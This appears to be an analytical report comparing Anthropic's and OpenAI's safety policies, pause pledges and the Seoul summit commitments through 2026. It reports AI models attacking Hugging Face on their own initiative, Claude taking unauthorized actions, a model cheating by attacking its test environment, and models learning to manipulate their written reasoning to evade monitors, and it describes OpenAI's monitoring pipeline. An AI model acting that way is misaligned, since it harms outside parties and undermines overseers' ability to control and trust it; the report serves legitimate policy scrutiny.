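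Anthropic also ruled out counting AI assistance that only keeps progress at its usual speed. If the pace of progress would have halved without AI, and AI restores it to normal, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, but the threshold is not met. The company chose this rule because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may stay steady. That reasoning makes sense for concerns about speed, but less so for theft or sabotage, which would be just as dangerous at a company where AI does half the research and overall progress is no faster than before.

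By the autumn, it was in question whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. In its August report, Anthropic placed its July models below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97, just short of 2, from the figures in the unredacted report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

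On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and had judged a day earlier that its newest released model did not qualify. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Half of the first condition in the appendix was therefore arguably met. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor would reach the threshold soon, which would be hard to establish with OpenAI and Google DeepMind so close.

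### The argument over the pledge

Anthropic's main defence of version 3.0 is that the danger from AI depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while the rest continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that he did not think "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

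A second reason is that Anthropic might have been unable to meet the higher levels of its old policy alone. It cites the RAND report on protecting model weights, which ranks security from SL1 to SL5. RAND judged SL5, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have written its future levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose. SL5 is a somewhat weak example, though, because Anthropic itself now recommends roughly SL4 security for its two most demanding thresholds.

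Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who defended the change in a personal capacity, argues that if finding that a model has crossed a threshold can halt the company's main business, the people assessing the model have a strong reason to avoid that finding. The February judgement on Opus 4.6 shows how much discretion they had, since even Anthropic thought its assessments too subjective. Consistent with Karnofsky's argument, the company declared a major threshold met in November, when doing so no longer forced it to stop anything. But it made the declaration in a prospectus, where leaving out a material risk can bring lawsuits, so the softer policy may not be the reason.

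Critics objected most to the broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises "that many people relied upon when making important decisions". Karnofsky answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, and had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He allows that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later back out.

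The warning in the 2024 footnote only partly answers the complaint. A careful reader of it knew that Anthropic might lower its safeguards once a reckless competitor was posing a serious risk. But in version 3.0 Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Instead of using the exception, it removed the rule beforehand because it thought it would probably need the exception. People who had joined the company, or trusted it more than its competitors, because of the pledge had no notice that it might remove the rule early.

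*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, takes a middle position. It welcomes the Roadmap and the Risk Reports as gains in transparency but notes that both still rely largely on the company's own reporting. GovAI's reviewers worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than maintain promises it will not follow in practice. They leave open whether the change will do good overall, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The preference for honesty is hard to dispute, but it assumes that Anthropic would have broken the pledge when the time came. Karnofsky and Kaplan give reasons to think so. If they are right, the pledge was already worth less before February 2026 than people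 believed.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

The collective-action argument does not support everything Anthropic uses it to justify. It explains why a developer might refuse to stop while its competitors continue without safeguards, but it gives no reason to continue if those competitors have also stopped or are a year behind. By itself, the argument supports a conditional pledge, which Anthropic had had since 2024.

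To justify dropping the pledge, Anthropic needs its other argument, that no single developer can achieve some safeguards alone. If that is true, promising "safeguards or a pause" means pausing indefinitely. Whether that would be a mistake again depends on what other developers are doing. The disagreement is about who has to prove what. Anthropic could have promised to stop unless it published evidence that a named competitor was close behind and poorly protected. The rule on marginal risk in its Risk Reports has some of this effect, because the company must explain its reasoning and obtain the Trust's approval. But the rule applies only once Anthropic has decided that the industry-wide risk is high and that its defence relies on comparison with other developers, and training can continue in the meantime.

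The appendix would also pose a problem if the whole industry adopted it. Each developer that was not clearly in the lead would delay only after seeing strong evidence that all the others had contained the risk. They could all keep training while waiting for one another indefinitely, even if all of them would prefer a joint halt. Anthropic seems aware of this, since it writes that third parties with authority over all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to put its recommendations into effect.

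Events in 2026 provided some evidence of how much a company loses by pausing alone. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before going back. The incidents that led to this happened in a test for which Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards.

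The training delay that Dario Amodei disclosed on 30 November was a clearer case. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. It may extend the delay in January if it is not satisfied. Amodei described the decision as proactive and said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In both accounts, Anthropic acted without needing a rival to agree first. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

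The essay *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* had already argued that the usual case against pausing alone ignores many of a pause's possible effects. The share price suggests that a six-week delay need not make investors lose confidence, which was one of the feared effects. It is weak evidence about a year-long delay, during which competitors could release several new models. There is also no public record of Anthropic halting training in the two and a half years when it was required to do so under some conditions, yet it halted training twice within a few months of dropping that requirement. The most likely explanation is that models had become more dangerous by then. Still, the company was plainly able to stop by itself for a while, which weakens the claim that it could not promise to do so.

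Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, continues to call a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants developers to slow down instead, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts Amodei's case for staying at the front, which is that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's practices are still "woefully inadequate", and that by Amodei's account a company can set an example from second place.

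### The Roadmap's record

Anthropic set its first Roadmap goals on 19 February 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archive and the update log that Anthropic (2026) keeps beside its current goals contain enough dates to check the Roadmap goals. The table lists each deliverable separately, so a goal with two parts has two rows.

| Goal | First target | Later date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
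|---|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Met; logged 2 April |
| Moonshot Phase 1: work out what extreme security would require and cost | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Moved, then largely done |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None | Met |
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | None | Met on 29 March |
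| Follow-up: a new data-retention goal, or notice that there will be none | 11 May 2026 | None | Notice given on 5 May; the work goes on without a date |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Met; logged 8 July |
| Attack testing that outdoes paid outside testers | 1 January 2027 | None | Met early, on 6 October 2026 |
| Checks that training follows Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | None | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
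| Proposal on evaluators embedded in AI companies | 15 December 2026 | None | Open |
| Proposal on controlling the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Central, AI-monitored records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Broad improvement in security | 1 July 2027 | None | Open; widened in October |

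Of the eight items that have closed, Anthropic met five without changing the date, moved the date of one, retired one, and closed the data-retention follow-up by declining to set a new goal. Anthropic logged two of the five after their target dates, one by a day and the other by a week. It may have finished them on time, since it recorded only that the work was complete by the date of the log entry.

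Some of these successes mean more than others. One goal required only an internal report, and another required Anthropic only to choose some projects and begin work. The company had said in advance that it was "highly confident" of meeting both. The attack-testing goal was harder, and Anthropic had given itself only moderate odds. It compared an automated system with the outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks, using eight questions about biological weapons against three generations of its classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic designed and judged the comparison itself and has not yet published the details, but the numbers are specific enough for others to challenge.

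Anthropic postponed Phase 1 ten days before it was due, explaining that the same staff could do more good on its broad security goal. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks, which have no connection to the internet, were practical within a year or two. By October it had changed its view and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It admitted that it had done little work on the matching physical security, which was part of the original goal.

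The goal tied to Anthropic's constitution, its published account of how it wants Claude to behave, fared worst. Anthropic had promised to check samples of its training data against the document, examine models' internal workings, and thoroughly test its safety arguments. It did much of this, but it tested the arguments less than it had intended and stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that other reviews had missed. The target date passed on 1 October, and the company retired the goal eighteen days later. An outside grader might well have recorded a partial miss. Anthropic says it is still considering what should replace the goal, so alignment, one of the Roadmap's four areas, has no dated target.

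Anthropic's eight self-graded results in eight months are too few to establish a success rate. They do show that the company keeps a usable log and will publish an unflattering entry. But the results cannot show how it would behave if a goal required giving up a product launch, because none of these goals could delay one.

The timing of the open goals is more worrying than the grades. In the Roadmap, Anthropic wrote that dramatic automation of research was plausible "as soon as early 2027" and that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. In November 2026, it declared the research threshold met. The central records meant to reveal sabotage or theft were not due until January, and the broad security work was not due until the following July. Under the old policy, such a gap could have forced a halt. The six-week delay covers part of the gap, and Anthropic alone will decide in January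 whether the delay was long enough.

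## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and compute pledge

Anthropic's Roadmap gives each goal a target date and an entry in a public log. OpenAI's first large safety promise, made three years earlier, had one distant date and gave outsiders no way to follow its progress. Five months after making that promise, OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, a more exact document that was first seriously tested in August 2026.

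### The 20% compute pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast scale. OpenAI promised the work a share of its computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

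The words "to date" meant that the pledge covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Since AI companies add computing power quickly, a fixed amount soon becomes a small share of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and doubled its total every year. The pledge would provide 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. By the fourth year, OpenAI would have 800 units, and the team's 5 would be about 0.6% of the total.

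OpenAI did not say it would spread the promised compute evenly over time. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total at the end. It was also unclear who would get the compute. In one sentence of the announcement, OpenAI promised it to "this effort", apparently the new team. In another, it promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, on which it expected many teams to work.

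Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. The team had an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. Five of them said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team was short of compute from the start. The team published research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled.

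OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 members. The company said it was integrating their work more deeply with the rest of its research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn's sources had a reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised the company. Leike supported their account under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. This is fairly strong evidence that the team did not get the compute. It does not prove a breach, because the pledge was so loose that OpenAI could hardly break it before its final day, in July 2027. OpenAI could have delivered most of the total in the last year and counted other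 teams' work towards it.

The research goal has the same deadline, and OpenAI does not seem close to meeting it. Jakub Pachocki, who holds Sutskever's former post as OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### The beta framework of December 2023

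OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each model got two ratings per area, one without safeguards and one with them.

OpenAI could release a model only if the second rating, its risk with safeguards, was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. In the framework's worked example, staff discover a better way of prompting models and forecast that the next model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, when it finishes training. OpenAI then stops training it until there are safeguards that would bring the risk down to high, though work that makes the model safer may continue.

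In this example, OpenAI stops because of a forecast, before the dangerous model exists. This addresses the main difficulty of writing a trigger for training, provided someone makes the forecast and the company's leaders accept it. The framework also called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's policy at the time required tests after a fourfold increase, so OpenAI would have tested twice over the same increase.

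The rating with safeguards was less sound because OpenAI obtained it by running the same capability tests on the safeguarded model. A model that has learned to refuse questions about weapons will do badly on these tests but still have the knowledge, which a user with a good jailbreak or a thief with the weights may be able to extract. In 2025 OpenAI called this method "flawed" and dropped it.

The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, made the final decisions, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. The company's leaders could act without the group, and the board could overrule the leaders. OpenAI kept this arrangement when it rewrote the rest of the framework.

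### What version 2 changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, is dated 15 April 2025.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical risk, with and without safeguards | High and Critical capability |
| Areas with limits attached | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
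| Release | Only at medium risk or lower with safeguards | At High, only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Only at high risk or lower with safeguards | At Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which must also sufficiently minimise the risk during development |
| Testing | Includes every rise in effective compute of more than twofold | Before release; during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
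| If a rival is less careful | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its requirements on four conditions |

OpenAI removed the two lower levels because they had played no part in its decisions. It said in both the framework and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it changed the tests because models that reason step by step had begun to gain new abilities without much extra training. As a result, the company was releasing improved models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up.

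That is a good argument for automated tests and perhaps for relying less on compute as an alarm, but it doesn't explain why tests during development became optional. Under version 2, OpenAI applies the framework during training only if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, and it chooses the point at which to do so. Critical capabilities are supposed to be dangerous before release, when a thief could steal the model or the model itself could misbehave, so a fixed testing schedule would be most useful at this stage. OpenAI also weakened the test requirements. The beta called for versions of the model fine-tuned (given extra training) for the particular misuse. Version 2 calls for a version that hardly ever refuses, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

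The removal of persuasion is the easiest change to see. The beta rated a model critical in this area if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. It argues that the problem needs society-wide solutions and doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But the beta defined catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms and still included persuasion. The new framework added five criteria, one of which requires that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow distortion of elections would probably fail that test, however serious it became. The replacement measures may well reduce misuse, but none would stop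 OpenAI from releasing a model that was too persuasive.

A change to the autonomy category matters more for when a halt is required. In the beta, a model reached the Critical level if it could copy itself out past OpenAI's security, or survive and replicate outside with little human help. Version 2 moved self-replication to a list of research subjects that do not trigger a halt. OpenAI's reason was that it did not yet understand well enough how self-replication could cause severe harm. Only the automation of AI research kept a Critical level from the old autonomy category.

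Other changes made the framework stricter or clearer. The beta's first test for critical cyber capability was whether a model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any model could ever meet. Version 2 lowers the threshold to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI must also consider harm by a misaligned model as well as by a malicious user, and it needs safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model with High cyber capability on a large scale internally. Staff must justify each set of safeguards in a written report. The framework lists the security controls that a High model requires, and it uses the word "halt", which the beta did not.

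Stein-Perlman's complaint about Anthropic's policy, that general standards leave too much to a few executives, applies at least as well to OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize". The halt on development also has a loophole. It lasts until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", and a company can specify safeguards quickly. Elsewhere the framework sets the much more demanding condition that the safeguards actually work during development, but it does not say that development stays halted until they do. The framework also does not contain a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level", which in effect sets an event deadline for writing one.

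### The competitor clause

Version 2 allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable ones. OpenAI's reasoning is that such a system would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Anthropic had added a similar escape clause six months earlier. OpenAI's has four conditions:

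1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
2. It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The first condition makes the clause difficult to abuse because developers know little about one another's safeguards, so it is hard to meet. The fourth lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards almost to the level of its least careful competitor's. If safeguards were scored out of ten and a rival released a dangerous model with a score of two, OpenAI could drop from eight to three and still satisfy the condition. The second condition is supposed to prevent such a drop, but the more dangerous the rival's model is, the easier it is to argue that an OpenAI model with weaker safeguards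 adds little to the danger. If several developers reasoned this way in turn, each could add a little danger and the total could be large.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", though the framework doesn't say how much weight this factor gets. If the group considered that risk high, it could judge weaker safeguards sufficient. OpenAI would then have changed no requirement and would have nothing to acknowledge publicly. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its posts on the first Critical model in August and September 2026, when its first concern was its own security.

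### What OpenAI paused in 2026

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face on their own initiative. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that had not been involved in the attack.

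OpenAI halted several kinds of work for different lengths of time. The dates below come from its August and September posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Reinforcement learning, listed in two rows, trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

| What OpenAI paused | How long | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|
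| Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | From immediately after the July incident, for varying periods | A check of each workload, with new controls where needed |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | Two weeks | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | More than two weeks; restarted on 28 August | New safety and security requirements for the run |
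| Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls | From 7 August; much of it still paused on 18 August | Moving each workload to a compliant environment |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | No end announced by then |

OpenAI did not publish the date it first held back the largest run, so the exact length of the pause is unknown. It continued smaller-scale training throughout, partly to collect evidence about model behavior before going ahead with the largest run.

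OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model at the time. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge.

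On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and built a working attack that took control of the computer running the browser. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. According to Axios, the public release followed on Thursday, 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI first said the model might be Critical.

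To test whether Astra would repeat the July incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. With its production safeguards removed, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. On a separate set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are large improvements, but OpenAI knew about the July incident while preparing Astra, so the simulated tests are weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. Other layers of protection would also still need to catch the roughly one in twelve jailbreak attempts that Astra did not refuse.

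### Whether the framework required the pause

The two-week pause was probably voluntary. OpenAI had rated its models no higher than High until August, and the framework does not require a halt at that level. It does require safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had good reason to doubt that its safeguards were adequate, because its models had just attacked an outsider, so pausing to repair them was consistent with the framework.

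Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". The framework requires extra safeguards during development for a model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. On 7 August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. Anthropic's policy had treated a model as over the threshold if the company could not rule it out, but OpenAI's framework has no such rule, so OpenAI acted a little earlier than its framework required.

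OpenAI also stopped less than the text seems to require. Version 2 requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model, but OpenAI continued some of Astra's training throughout. It can defend this by pointing to the word "specified", since the halt applies only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. It listed stricter controls on the day it announced its finding, and if that list counted as specifying the standard, the mandatory halt ended almost immediately. The longer pauses would then follow from the other requirement, that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development. This reading is plausible, but nobody outside the company can test it because there was no published standard to compare the controls against.

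OpenAI ended its biggest pause on 28 August, when it restarted its largest run. Four days later it formally declared Astra Critical, the strictest trigger in the framework. The company may have had everything in place by then, but an outsider who waited for the official designation before checking for a halt would have found only some smaller experiments on hold.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* asked in August whether the pause would hold under commercial pressure. It lasted long enough for OpenAI to do a good deal of security work, at what the company called "great cost". OpenAI had announced no launch date for Astra, so the length of any delay is unknown. The episode is still better evidence for safety frameworks than anything in OpenAI's earlier record. A threshold written in 2023 and revised in 2025 led the company to restrict work on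 its most valuable unreleased model and to disclose this the day after it reached its conclusion, although OpenAI alone decided when the work could resume.

### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* calls this a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. It also reports that OpenAI insisted the new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the attack.

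OpenAI appears not to have published the rewrite by early December 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law and leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as the foundation. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI set out early guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. It now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. Such a rule would restore a fixed checkpoint during training, which version 2 had removed.

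OpenAI has therefore missed the event deadline it set itself in 2025. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI had written "expect", so it broke no commitment. As a result of the delay, it had to work out its Critical safeguards in a few weeks, for a model it was already training and preparing to sell.

### The proposal for shared checks

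By then OpenAI's leaders were arguing that company frameworks were not enough. In his September essay, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling when necessary. He also wanted frameworks like OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. In the meantime, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Nine days after the essay, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together on safety problems. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents.

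OpenAI published the most developed version on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company. It calls keeping people in control both "the reason to keep building AI" and a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a series of steps that the laboratories would agree on, with safeguards due before each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the post, says the limits could rise as people became more capable and confidence in the safeguards grew.

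This is, in outline, a deadline-based halt provision. The deadline is the crossing of the next capability limit, and a developer that cannot show adequate safeguards by then does not proceed. OpenAI argues that developers should share the rule because a company that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors. A common limit would also avoid the standoff that Anthropic's conditional promises could produce, because every developer would have to meet the same test at the same level of capability.

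The trigger is still vague. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. OpenAI has decided to publish how its own scores have changed over time. Perplexity is a single number, so developers can compare scores if they use the same text and count it in the same way. But it mainly reflects the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI held back reinforcement learning runs in August, and such runs can make a model much better at hacking while barely changing its perplexity. OpenAI proposes to use other tests alongside perplexity, and these would have to measure much of the progress.

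OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. A summary of its proposal suggests that an agreement would also need to name who reviews the evidence and who can order a pause. OpenAI wants the first check to be on how well people can monitor a model, but has not said what evidence would be enough to pass. A serious standard could be hard for OpenAI itself to meet. It monitors models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and Pachocki says its ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it out.

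## The Seoul summit pledges due by February 2025

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, agreed to decide how much risk from their models was too much, and not to build any model they could not keep below that level. They promised to publish the details by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. OpenAI made a similar proposal in November 2026, that all leading developers should stop at the same limits until their safeguards were ready.

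### What the companies promised

The UK and South Korean governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a voluntary agreement. The first signatories included most of the big American developers, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu in China. Each company pledged to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained how it would keep its models below them and what it would do if a model reached one.

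Paragraph IV ends with the halt provision. In extreme cases, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards would hold its risks under the limits they have set.

This pledge covers development as well as release, and it makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But each company sets its own thresholds. One company could set its limit at a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen, another at a model that helps an expert invent a new one, and both would keep the pledge. Each company also judges whether its own models have reached the limit, although the agreement says that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

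The signatories also wrote that their "approaches" under all eight paragraphs might evolve, provided they explained the changes publicly. Paragraph IV, the halt provision, is one of the eight, so a company can arguably loosen it by publishing its reasons. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause pledge is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of paragraph IV, but the company published its reasons.

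Tying the publication deadline to a summit had an advantage over the event-based deadlines in company policies, because the French government controlled the date and no signatory could postpone it. However, a company that published nothing faced no penalty. It also had no thresholds to trigger its promise to halt, so missing the deadline delayed when that promise could take effect.

### Who published

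Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. The table combines dates from the companies' documents with METR's lists. An asterisk marks the later signatories.

| Company | First framework | Met the February 2025 deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 17 May 2024 | Yes; revised on 4 February 2025 |
| Naver, Magic* | 2024 | Yes |
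| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | Draft dated 10 February 2025; full version dated 20 August 2025 | With a draft only |
| Nvidia* | By March 2025 | Unclear |
| Samsung | A framework for AI that runs on its devices | In part |
| IBM | A summary of its existing practices, with no framework for severe risks | No |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI*, MiniMax* | None by late 2025 | No |

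The deadline evidently had some effect. Three of the sixteen original signatories had a framework before the summit, and five published their first in the month it was due. Some of the others may have had little to write about, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several of the companies that published nothing were not building such models. Companies did not have to declare this, so outsiders cannot tell a company that thought itself exempt from one that ignored its promise.

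The agreement also required more than publishing on time. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the original sixteen companies had not fully met the pledge. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework. The Midas Project campaigns for tighter control of AI companies and grades strictly. But its main criticism of the better frameworks, that their risk thresholds were vague, is based on a standard the companies had accepted in Seoul.

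### xAI's draft and its missing numbers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the deadline with an eight-page draft that bound it to very little. xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development", which exempted every model it had or was building. It planned to release an updated version "within three months".

The draft listed tests that xAI might use but left the limits undecided. For a test of practical virology, the limit was "X% (e.g. 15%)", next to an average of 22.1% for expert virologists and 35.4% for the best language model of the time. The example limits for several other tests were also below existing models' scores. xAI presumably expected its safeguards to lower the scores, since the draft called safeguards adequate only if its model Grok stayed within the limits. In that case, the method had the same flaw as the tests of safeguarded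 models that OpenAI dropped two months later.

The three months after the draft ended on 10 May 2025. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that The Midas Project noticed when the date passed without a final version. xAI released Grok 4 in July and, according to TIME, had still not published a safety report for it at the end of August. This may not have broken the draft policy, which exempted models already in development in February, because Grok 4 could have been one of them. But the exemption let xAI launch a major new model while its only safety framework was a draft with blanks in it.

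xAI's full version (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the company's own deadline and more than six months after the Paris summit.

| | Draft, February 2025 | Full version, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only future ones | xAI's models in general |
| Limits on dangerous knowledge | Blanks for six public tests in biology and hacking | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry |
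| Limit on dishonesty | Blank, with "<50%" as an example | Lie in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK |
| Limits on power-seeking and resistance to correction | Blanks | None |
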